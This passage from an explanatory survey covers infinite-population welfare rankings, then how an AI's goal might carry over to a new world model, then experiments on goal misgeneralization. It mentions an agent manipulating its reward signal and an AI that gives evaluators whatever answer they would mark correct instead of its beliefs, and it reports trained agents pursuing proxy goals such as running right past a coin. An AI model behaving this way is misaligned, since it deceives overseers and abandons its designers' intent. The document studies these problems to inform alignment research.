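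The proof's first step ranks world Y above world X if rearranging finitely many people's welfare in Y can make it better than X for someone and worse for no one. Two worlds can't each rank above the other. If they did, some finite rearrangement of Y would be better than Y by Pareto, which is impossible because rearranging finitely many numbers never changes their sum. This step leaves many pairs of worlds unranked. The second step fills these gaps with a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, which says that any consistent partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The theorem's proof relies on the axiom of choice.

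Pareto and anonymity do not single out the total, even where welfare can be added up. Suppose two worlds differ only for two people, who have 4 and 0 in the first world and 1 and 1 in the second. The total ranks the first world higher. A rule that compares the worst-off people first ranks the second higher, and it also satisfies Pareto and anonymity. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, discusses complete rankings of both kinds for infinite worlds. Extending total welfare, rather than another value that satisfies the same two conditions, requires a further condition, as when we required ‖2‖ = 2.

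### No real-valued measure

In finite worlds, total welfare gives each world a number as well as ranking the worlds. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function can give every infinite world a real number, with higher numbers for better worlds, and satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity.

Two levels of welfare are enough to prove this. We can number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and label each with a different fraction between 0 and 1 so that every fraction is used. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let W(r) be the world in which people with labels below r have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Let W⁺(r) be the same world with one more person raised to 1. By Pareto, W⁺(r) gets a higher number than W(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

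Now take any s greater than r. Infinitely many people have labels between r and s, and they have 1 in W(s) but not in W(r). So W(s) is better than W⁺(r) too. If the extra person in W⁺(r) does not have 1 in W(s), we can first swap that person with somebody labelled between r and s, which finite anonymity allows. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions.

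### No explicit description

Svensson's ranking exists if we accept the axiom of choice, but his proof gives no way to find out how it ranks a particular pair of worlds. In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly.

Zame (2007) confirmed this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* for worlds in which welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. He assumed a complete and consistent ranking, finite anonymity, and only a weak form of Pareto, by which a world is better if it is better for everyone. He showed that any such ranking, treated as a set of pairs of worlds, would be non-measurable, like the wild solutions to Cauchy's equation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Robert Solovay had already constructed a version of set theory that is strong enough for almost all of ordinary analysis but contains no non-measurable sets of real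 numbers, so no such ranking exists in it. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it meets the conditions.

Lauwers obtained a similar result for worlds in which everyone has 0 or 1, assuming that a world is better if infinitely many people gain and nobody loses. His proof uses the ranking to construct another object that needs the axiom of choice. Any infinite set of whole numbers, such as {3, 7, 8, 20, …}, can be used to cut the line of people into blocks. The ranking then determines whether giving 1 to the odd-numbered blocks is worse than giving 1 to the even-numbered blocks. If it is, removing the first number from the set reverses the answer, because the old second block becomes the first. If it isn't, removing other numbers can reverse the answer. So every infinite set contains infinite subsets with opposite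 answers, and no explicit rule can produce answers like that. The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared proving that something exists without constructing it to announcing that a treasure exists without revealing where it is, and Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure.

Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any ranking with finite anonymity must fail to put one world strictly above the other for almost all pairs. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly changed Svensson's construction and obtained a ranking that strictly orders almost all pairs, though we still can't consult such a ranking. The error does not affect Zame's other theorems.

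### The overtaking criterion

If we give up completeness, we can have an explicit rule. The best known such rule is the overtaking criterion, which economists introduced in 1965. It puts people or generations in a fixed order and keeps a running total of welfare for each world. One world is better than another if, from some point on, its running total stays higher.

This rule extends the old total. If two worlds differ for only finitely many people, their running totals eventually differ by a fixed amount, equal to the difference in those people's total welfare. For the same reason, the rule satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. It still doesn't assign each world a real number, and Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function preserves its comparisons.

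Its main weakness is that the verdict can depend on the order in which we count people. Suppose there are two endless groups, A and B. In world X, everyone in A has welfare 1 and everyone in B has 0. In world Y it is the other way round. Here are the running totals for two ways of counting the same people:

| People counted | X, in the order A, A, B, … | Y, in the order A, A, B, … | X, in the order B, B, A, … | Y, in the order B, B, A, … |
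|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the first order X is always ahead, and in the second Y is. Nobody's welfare has changed.

When the infinite population is a series of generations, we could insist on using the order in which they live. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, reply that this goes against the reason for wanting anonymity. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that a person's position in time should not matter. If a single generation contains infinitely many people, those people also have no natural order.

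Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses an ultrafilter to turn the running totals into infinite numbers, as the theory of numerosities does. Welfare of 1 in every period has the value ω, welfare of 2 in every period has 2ω, and an extra 7 units in any period adds exactly 7. If we accept only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, we recover the overtaking criterion. If we choose one ultrafilter, we can compare every pair of worlds, but some verdicts depend on that arbitrary choice. For example, if we count people in the order A, B, A, B and so on, the choice of ultrafilter determines whether X is better than Y or equal to it, just as it determined whether there are more even numbers than odd ones.

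On this account, delay can matter a great deal. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one period gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is worth ω less. Ord accepts this because taking 1 unit from every period of the original stream gives the same result, and by Pareto that is worse.

### Dropping anonymity

One way to get a finite total is to count some people's welfare more than others'. If we multiply the first person's welfare by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, the third's by 1/8 and so on, the sum is finite whenever welfare is bounded, and it satisfies Pareto. Economists often discount later welfare in this way, a practice Ramsey called "ethically indefensible".

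Discounting also changes the ranking of finite worlds. It makes 1 unit of welfare for the first person worth more than 1.5 units for the second, even if nobody else exists. Ord objects that this gives up our judgements about finite worlds to solve a problem that arises only in infinite ones.

*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* gives a more principled reason to drop anonymity. It argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. This seriously challenges impartial benevolence, but Pareto alone doesn't determine whom to favour.

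### Weakening Pareto

We could instead keep full anonymity and weaken the Pareto condition. If welfare comes only in the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can measure a world by the welfare of its worst-off person. This measure is a real number that stays the same however people are rearranged and rises whenever everyone gains. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that a suitable measure, also unchanged by any rearrangement, exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the negative and positive whole numbers.

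The worst-off rule illustrates this drawback. Under this rule, the world gets no better if one person stays at 0 while infinitely many others rise from 0 to 1.

*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) develops an approach that ranks worlds by long-run average welfare. This approach also weakens Pareto, because an average over infinitely many people does not change when one of them gains. The average still depends on the order in which people are counted. In the table, X has an average of 2/3 in the first order and 1/3 in the second.

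### Accepting incomparability

Another response is to keep Pareto and a form of impartiality, and conclude that some worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others. Goodman and Lederman replace anonymity with permutation invariance. If one world is at least as good as another, it must still be at least as good after we rearrange people in the same way in both. Unlike full anonymity, permutation invariance is compatible with Pareto, because if one world is better for someone and worse for no one, that is still true after the same rearrangement of both worlds.

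But it rules out comparing X and Y. Exchanging groups A and B turns X into Y and Y into X, so neither can be better. They can't be equally good either. Suppose they were, and let X⁻ be X with one member of A lowered from 1 to 0. X is better than X⁻, so Y would also be better than X⁻. The rest of A is still infinite, so we can match it with B and exchange those two groups. This turns Y into X⁻ and X⁻ into Y, so X⁻ would also be better than Y, which is a contradiction.

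Goodman and Lederman also found a ranking that includes every comparison made by any ranking that satisfies Pareto and permutation invariance. If everyone's welfare is 0 or 1, this ranking counts one world as at least as good as another when only finitely many people are worse off in it and at least as many are better off. Massas proposed the same rule for the sizes of collections.

Worlds with any finite number of welfare levels require a third condition. If one world is at least as good as another, averaging each of them with any third world, person by person and with the same weights, must not reverse this ranking. Together with the other conditions, this means that any comparison of worlds that differ for only finitely many people must agree with the total. Suppose someone thought that giving two people welfare levels of 1 and 1 was at least as good as giving them 4 and 0. By permutation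 invariance, 1 and 1 would also be at least as good as 0 and 4. Averaging these two judgements would make 1 and 1 at least as good as 2 and 2, which contradicts Pareto. An egalitarian might well reject the third condition for this reason. If infinitely many welfare levels are possible, the resulting ranking is no longer the most complete one.

Some readers may find this much incomparability hard to accept. Askell, who proves similar results for worlds with different populations, calls it "ubiquitous" and thinks it creates serious puzzles about which actions are permissible, even for non-consequentialists.

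Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparability in general, using two principles about lotteries. One is that a lottery is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. The other is that a lottery can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other lottery. Infinite worlds make it easy to see how these could conflict. Let P, Q, R and S be endless groups of people, and let a fair coin decide their welfare:

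| Group | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Everyone has an even chance of 10 or 0 in the first lottery and of 11 or 1 in the second, so by the first principle the second lottery is better. But whichever outcomes we compare, one group is 9 units worse off in the second lottery while the other three groups are better off. On Goodman and Lederman's ranking, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by the second principle the second lottery can't be better. Anyone who accepts incomparability here has to give up one of the two principles, and both are very plausible.

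### Using position in space or time

We can avoid much of the incomparability by considering where and when people live. "Expansionist" rules do this by comparing the welfare inside a region of space and time as the region grows. *Infinite utility* (2021) notes that ordering locations lets us rank worlds that would otherwise be incomparable, but that if people are what matters, it is hard to see why their locations should count.

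Expansionist rules can conflict with Pareto. Suppose people in A have welfare 10, people in B have −10, and they live along a line in the repeating order A, A, B. Each block of three adds 10 to the total. In a second world, the same people each have one more unit of welfare, but they live in the repeating order B, B, A. Each block now adds −9 − 9 + 11 = −7. An expansionist must call the second world worse, although everyone in it is better off. Askell thinks we should keep Pareto for people and reject expansionism.

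In 1995, James Cain pointed out a similar conflict involving time. In his example, infinitely many immortal people are all happy at first. Each day one more person becomes miserable for ever, and everyone's turn eventually comes. On any day, only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy. But each person has finitely many happy days followed by endless misery. This world looks wonderful if we judge it day by day, but terrible if we judge it person by person. Most later writers on infinite ethics have favoured judging person by person.

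Ord's method also has trouble with space, because it needs a privileged point from which to start adding, and physical space doesn't seem to have one. Suppose one person lives at each whole number on a line except 0. In one world the people at positive numbers have welfare 1 and the rest have 0, and in another the people at negative numbers have welfare 1 and the rest have 0. If we count outwards from 0, the two running totals stay equal. If we count outwards from 5, the first world's total eventually becomes 10 higher and stays 10 higher, while if we start from −5, the same happens for the second world.

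## Carrying an AI's goal over to a new model of the world

Economists who rank infinite worlds still describe them in terms of people and their welfare, as they do finite worlds. But an AI system that replaces its model of the world may lose the terms its goal was defined in. Extending the goal then requires first matching states of the new model to states of the old one. Formal proposals for doing this differ mainly in what they preserve, such as how the world behaves, which choices are best, or how likely events are.

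### Matching how two models behave

One way to avoid the problem is to state the goal in terms of the system's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal in its input. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The method covers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the world's current state. The designer has given every state of the old model a utility, a number for how desirable it is. The agent needs a map from each new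 state to one old state, or to several old states, each with a probability. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models are nearly identical, the map should be nearly a perfect match. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one from old states to new ones and scores the pair as follows:

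1. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same starting from the old model.
3. Compare the sensor readings that each state produces with those of its translation.
4. Add up the differences for all states and actions, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

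The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two probability distributions are the same, and infinite when the approximation assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best result of ten runs was:

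| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about even chances | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The match is imperfect. Suppose the agent is at the right end of the new corridor and moves left. In the old model, this becomes a move from place 4 to place 3. Translating the result back into the new model gives a 71.5 per cent chance of place 4, which is correct, and a 28.3 per cent chance of place 3. Still, the goal carries over as most people would expect.

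De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent should stand one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. This answer matches places by counting from the left, which the sensor readings rule out. In the old model, the sensors detect the right end at the fourth of four places, but in the new model they detect neither end at the fourth of five. A map that matched these two places would assign zero probability to the reading the agent actually gets.

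Other goals carry over less neatly. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the middle of the new corridor a utility of about 0.5. That number comes from the symmetry of the corridor, not from what the designer wanted.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also does not cover continuous models, new sensors or time steps of a different length. The search found several solutions that no small change would improve, so the answer can depend on where the search starts.

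Structure alone also can't distinguish between two states that behave in the same way. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a lamp on in a room it can't see into, and it can press a switch that toggles the lamp. On and off behave in exactly the same way, so a map between the old and new models that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, and an agent with the wrong map would try to keep the lamp off. We had the same trouble telling i from −i. Knowing whether the lamp is currently on would break the tie, but de Blanc's score doesn't use this information.

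### Keeping the best choices best

Constantin (2015), in *Extension & Universality*, proposed preserving choices, meaning that if we translate a goal from the new model back into the old one, the best decision in the old model should still be the best. Her example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores from demographic data, with the goal of minimizing the sum of its squared errors. Adding a variable doesn't change this goal, so the upgrade is worthwhile if it reduces that sum. If the upgrade also changed the goal, for instance by adding the new variable's coefficient to the sum, the best model by the new goal might be worse by the old one.

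Taken literally, this condition preserves very little. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water could come to prefer water to coffee without violating it, because tea would still be their first choice. But when there was no tea, they would now choose water over coffee.

Constantin suspected a link with the Hahn–Banach theorem, but she did not state the conjecture and said she might be "entirely mistaken". The norm of a linear function, such as 3x + 2y, is the greatest value it takes on vectors of length 1. The theorem guarantees that a linear function defined on part of a space, such as a line in a plane, has a linear extension to the whole space with the same norm.

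We can test the idea on a small case. Let x be the amount of something a system already values, and y the amount of something new. The old function is f(x, 0) = x, which has norm 1. Its linear extensions are x + cy, where c is how much the system values the new thing. Which values of c keep the norm at 1 depends on how we measure the length of (x, y):

| Length of (x, y) | Values of c that keep the norm at 1 |
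|---|---|
| √(x² + y²) | only 0 |
| The larger of the sizes of x and y | only 0 |
| The sum of the sizes of x and y | every c from −1 to 1 |
| √(x² + xy + y²) | only 1/2 |

The first row uses Euclidean length, so the vector (1, c) has length √(1 + c²) and value 1 + c², and its value exceeds its length unless c is 0. When the length is the sum of the sizes of x and y, x + cy never exceeds it for c between −1 and 1. In the last row, the squared length x² + xy + y² equals (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4, so x + y/2 never exceeds the length. Setting c to 0 fails there, because (1, −1/2) has value 1 but a length of only about 0.87.

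Constantin's hunch was partly right. If the norm stays at 1, no vector of length 1 or less has a value above 1, the value of (1, 0), so the old best choice remains unbeaten among options of that size. But with the third measure of length, the system could value the new thing as much as the old one, ignore it, or dislike it just as strongly. Each of the other measures allows only one answer, but those answers differ. All four measures agree with the ordinary absolute value when y is zero, so the old cases don't determine which to use. There is also no agreed measure of length for a mixture of, say, health and friendship.

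We can sometimes calculate how much freedom the old cases leave. If a function is increasing and has the values 1 at 1 and 9 at 3, its value at 2 must lie between 1 and 9. In category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them, these lowest and highest possible values are simple examples of left and right Kan extensions. For 2^x, which we know at every fraction, the two extensions coincide at √2, so only one value is possible there. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) uses both extensions as reference points for judging how language models complete partial tables. For most of an AI's values, we have nothing like the requirement that a function increase, so we can't calculate such bounds.

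### Generalised models

Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* presents a framework intended to cover every change of model, from Aristotle's elements to quantum mechanics. A generalised model has a set of features, such as pressure and temperature. It also has a set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers, and a probability distribution over those environments. The ideal gas law, for instance, becomes a fact about which combinations of pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas are probable.

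A map between two models specifies which environments in one are compatible with which environments in the other. No set of environments in either model may be more probable than the set of all environments compatible with it in the other. Suppose an old model gives a room an even chance of being warm or cold, and a new model also includes humidity. A map that matches environments by temperature is allowed if the new probabilities of "warm and dry" and "warm and humid" add up to 0.5, but not if they add up to 0.6, because the old model gives "warm" a probability of only 0.5.

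So these maps can add detail to an old model but can't correct it. Armstrong treats corrections as a separate step, called improvements, and suggests that most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements. He says the framework's weaknesses include having no place for improvements and integrating features poorly into the mathematics. In the AXRP interview, he said he had built it mainly to be sure that all changes of model could be described in common terms. He also said he didn't know "whether it is useful except as a thinking tool".

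*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a post by a category theorist, argues that nobody has yet identified the right kind of map. Armstrong's maps make environments either compatible or incompatible, but the models assign probabilities. The post suggests using a joint probability distribution over both models' environments, from which we can recover each model's probabilities. This would handle the room with a 0.6 chance of being warm by giving probability 0.1 to cases that are cold in the old model and warm in the new one. But such a distribution exists for any two ordinary probability models, even if we treat them as unrelated, so we would still need a way to choose the right one.

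Even with a perfect map between the old and new models, the goal may not carry over well. When the new model only adds detail, we can give each new environment the utility of the old environment it corresponds to. Suppose the old goal was to keep the gas in a room at a comfortable temperature and pressure, and the old model did not distinguish between gases. If the new model does, a room full of air and a room full of nitrogen correspond to the same old environment. They therefore get the same utility, even though anyone in the nitrogen would suffocate.

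The new model may also contain environments that have no counterpart in the old one. Decision theorists have a rule for assigning probabilities in this situation, called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) credits to the economists Karni and Vierø. When someone discovers a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. Suppose rain had a probability of 0.75 and sun 0.25. If we then learn that snow is possible and give it 0.2, rain falls to 0.6 and sun to 0.2, so rain is still three times as likely as sun. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom behind the rule is that attitudes to risk do not change as awareness grows. The rule does not determine how likely snow is, or how good or bad it would be.

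### Definitions and distinctions

People usually learn everyday concepts from examples and would struggle to write down a formula for them. Armstrong's *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* contrasts two things people could learn this way. An ostensive definition points to examples of dogs and leaves the learner to generalise to the natural category that contains them. A distinction is any test that separates dogs from everything else in a particular environment.

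If all the dogs you had ever seen were small and black, and you had seen nothing else that was both, "small and black" would be a perfect distinction. In a larger environment, it would count small black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles, but extending the definition would lead to roughly the usual concept of a dog. The post applies this to the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes replied by producing a plucked chicken. Plato changed the wording to exclude the chicken instead of wondering whether it might be human, so he must already have had another concept of a human, for which "featherless biped" was only a distinction.

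Armstrong argues that neural networks typically learn distinctions, and that this is why they fail in new environments. Targets fail for the same reason. The weight of a factory's output may be a good way to tell productive nail factories from unproductive ones, until managers who are judged by weight start making heavier nails.

The contrast is useful, but it assumes there is a natural category to find. A definition by examples still fits many categories, and Armstrong acknowledges that several of them may be natural. Learners' other concepts can help. For example, someone who knows that animals can change posture doesn't need to see every dog both sitting and standing.

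*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that examples of good behaviour are not enough to make an AI honest. Its example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not about sunshine, which the reports do not record. They want the AI to say what it believes, but an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct behaves identically as long as the evaluators are right.

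Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The training answers correspond to the old cases of a mathematical concept, and both AIs extend them. To exclude the second AI, developers would need a further condition, such as one on how the system works inside. Training on behaviour alone may still produce an honest AI, and Friedl and colleagues also describe conditions under which feedback gives an AI an incentive to be honest.

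### One step or two

Extending a concept gradually can give a different result from extending it all at once. In Armstrong's example, the learner again starts with small black dogs, then meets wolves and Saint Bernards and extends "dog" to include both. If it treats this as the new definition when it meets all the other animals, it ends up with a category of dogs and wolves. Going straight from small black dogs to the full range of animals would have given it the usual category of dogs. If it had excluded Saint Bernards at the first step, it might have ended up with "small dogs". One reader found the general point plausible but the example unconvincing.

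A simpler case shows how it happens. Place animals on a line according to some measurement, with a known dog at 0 and a known non-dog at 10. Give each new animal the label of the nearest animal that already has one. Now suppose we meet animals at 4 and 6:

| Order | Animal at 4 | Animal at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | dog | not a dog |
| 4 first | dog | dog |
| 6 first | not a dog | not a dog |

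If we meet the animal at 4 first, we classify it as a dog because it is closer to 0 than to 10. The animal at 6 is then closest to the one at 4, so we classify it as a dog too.

In mathematics, too, the result of extending a concept can depend on the steps taken. If we extend cube roots to negative numbers first and keep those values when we add the complex numbers, the cube root of −8 is −2. If we go straight to the complex numbers and use the principal value, it is 1 + i√3.

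The natural remedy is to return to the original examples at every step and not treat earlier extensions as examples. In the table, this gives the first row regardless of the order. But it also discards anything learned along the way, and an early extension may have been an improvement.

### Combining the candidates

If several extensions seem reasonable, a system could try to satisfy all of them to some degree. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests giving each candidate diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources to divide between two candidate goals, worth 1 per unit and 1.1 per unit. If it adds the values themselves, it gives everything to the second goal. If it adds their logarithms, it gives 50 units to each, because the total falls sharply when either goal gets very little. Nobody knows the right balance between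 liberty and the absence of pain, but Armstrong thinks a wide range of compromises would lead to very good worlds.

Armstrong calls this a placeholder, not a full method, and says it does not really work for values that are strictly opposed. A goal of making paperclips combines easily with one of human flourishing, because a large universe has room for both, but a goal of causing suffering does not. If one candidate goal is to make a number between 0 and 100 as high as possible and the other is to make it as low as possible, maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the number and of its distance from 100 gives 50, which is not the best outcome under either goal.

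Filan used this weakness to strengthen his objection about the bank balance. Once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches the length at which the goal might switch from a high balance to a low one, the two candidate goals are exact opposites, so no compromise between them is possible. Filan also asked how a program would carry out Armstrong's proposal to ignore such reversals.

Armstrong answered that averaging would remove most of them, because for every candidate under which people suddenly care about the opposite, there is another under which they care twice as much, and we have no reason to prefer either. Filan objected that the average of caring about something and caring equally about its opposite is zero, so the system would be left with no goals.

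Whether averaging preserves the old value depends on which candidates we include. Each candidate multiplies the old value by some number, and a multiplier of 1 leaves it unchanged. Candidates with multipliers of 0 and 2 average to 1. A complete reversal has a multiplier of −1, so another candidate with a multiplier of 3 would have to balance it. Averaging therefore preserves the old value only if the candidates are already centred on it, and Filan wanted an explanation for that centring.

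Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, the question of why we may expect the future to resemble the past. He also appealed to simplicity, though he was wary of relying on it too much, and noted that people's other values do not reverse like this. His best reason is that most people, if asked, would say they do not want their values to reverse when the blockchain gets longer. Their answer would be evidence about the person, not just a feature of the formula. As Armstrong acknowledges, using this evidence requires an assumption about how what people say relates to what they value.

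Compromise also fails when the choice can't be divided. Given the two definitions of death, by the heart and by the brain, a cautious system might refuse to do anything that counts as killing under either. It would then never remove a beating heart from a donor whose brain had permanently stopped working, and people who needed a transplant would die. Each additional definition could forbid something else.

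No method of combining candidate goals can help if the right one is missing. Armstrong thinks finding good candidates may be harder than choosing between them. If an AI trained on videos of happy people is already undecided between making more such videos and making people happy, he considers most of the problem solved.

### Concepts that a new model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They look for conditions under which we can calculate a variable in the first model from those in the second, whatever the second model is like.

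The variable must meet two conditions. Once we know its value, knowing one part of the world must give us no more information about the other, and we must be able to determine the variable from either part alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give us practically no information about those in the other.

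The second model's hidden variables must account for everything that connects the two regions. Since both regions reveal the temperature, those variables must contain it. Conversely, a model could use the complete state of either region as its hidden variable, so a concept is certain to survive only if we can read it off from each region alone.

The result also holds approximately. If we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the two batches will usually have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, on average, the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

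This helps with another of de Blanc's examples, in which an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and its model changes from classical to quantum physics. The new model may not include atoms among its basic objects, but if it predicts the gas equally well and explains the connection between the gas's regions, we can calculate temperature from the new model. But many concepts do not meet the conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell note that two parts of the world may have no variable of this kind.

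Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation leads to a similar conclusion, starting from how a model organises information. *Condensation*, a 2025 post by Abram Demski, explains the theory using an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting that material in a separate notebook labelled for both reduces the amount of text fetched. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same information must use approximately the same concepts. Demski warns that nearly perfect organisation is not always possible, that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the system of labels is somewhat artificial.

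A variable in an AI's old model of the world need not match a single variable in its new one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a path that moves up or down at random at each step. Two people could each summarise the path by recording its position at a different set of times. No entry in one summary corresponds exactly to an entry in the other, but a few entries in one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well. Similarly, a goal about one old variable could carry over as a goal about several new ones.

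Both theories assume that the old and new models describe the same observations, so they do not cover cases in which the observations start to behave differently. Before heart surgery existed, death came close to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, since either the heart or the brain was enough to show whether someone had died. Afterwards, the heart and brain could indicate different answers, and neither theorem determines which the concept of death should follow.

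## Experiments on how trained goals extend to new situations

Researchers can create a small-scale version of the problem with the definition of death. They train a system on data in which two features always agree, then test it on cases where the features differ to see which one it learned to follow.

Most of these experiments change the situation but not the kinds of things that exist in it. For example, a coin moves to another part of a video game, or a user asks about money instead of code. Few test a true ontological shift, such as replacing atoms with quantum fields, so the results mostly concern the easier end of Armstrong's continuum.

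### Images with two features

Armstrong described a simple case in the AXRP interview. Each training image shows one handwritten digit above another. Images of two zeros have the label "zero", and images of two ones have the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could label the images equally well using only the upper left curve of one digit. Hundreds of such rules fit the labelled images.

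Unlabelled images narrow down which features the label might refer to. If the system also sees many images of a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together. Images with mismatched half-digits would give it reason to separate other features. But no number of unlabelled images can show whether the label refers to the top digit or the bottom one.

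Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark called HappyFaces around the same idea. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". Classifying by expression and classifying by caption therefore give the same answers on these images, just as the two definitions of a prime agree on all the old cases. A typical classifier might follow the caption because it is more prominent than the expression. That would be a mistake if the designers wanted it to recognise emotions, but not if they wanted it to read text.

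The task is therefore to produce two classifiers, one for each feature, using unlabelled images in which the caption and the face sometimes conflict. If both classifiers relied on the caption, they would average 75 per cent on a balanced test, since one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5 per cent when only 10 per cent of the unlabelled images contained a conflict. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling one conflicting image.

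One reader objected that this is mostly a clustering problem, because an algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and then combine the groups in two ways. The designers had also decided in advance that there were two features to find.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had already published a method for such problems, DivDis. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with several outputs, or "heads", each of which must fit the labelled data.
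2. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled data from the new domain.
3. Ask a person to label a few cases on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Requiring the heads to disagree would not be enough in the second step, because one head could rely on the same feature as another and always give the opposite answer.

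In one test, every waterbird in the training images appeared against water and every landbird against land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a system handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while a pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. In another test, each training image paired a handwritten zero with a car or a one with a truck. When the pairings varied, conventional methods identified the vehicle no better than chance, but DivDis was right over 75 per cent of the time, and one extra label was enough to choose the better head. In both tests, the original labels fit the designers' goal and its rival equally well, so extra labels were needed to choose between them.

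### Game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents this way on simple video games and then changed the games. The best known is CoinRun, in which the agent has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin.

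| Training | Test | What the agent went for |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | The right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line as the target | A red line and a yellow gem | The gem, 89 per cent of the time |
| Maze with twice as many chests as keys, and a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | All the keys, before opening the remaining chests |

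The CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, and it had learned to go right instead. The training rewards fitted both goals perfectly. In the maze, the rewards likewise fitted both reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. With the yellow line, it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

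The rewards distinguished keys from chests, since the agent got nothing for just picking up a key. But every key was useful while keys were scarce, and the agent kept collecting them when it had more than it needed.

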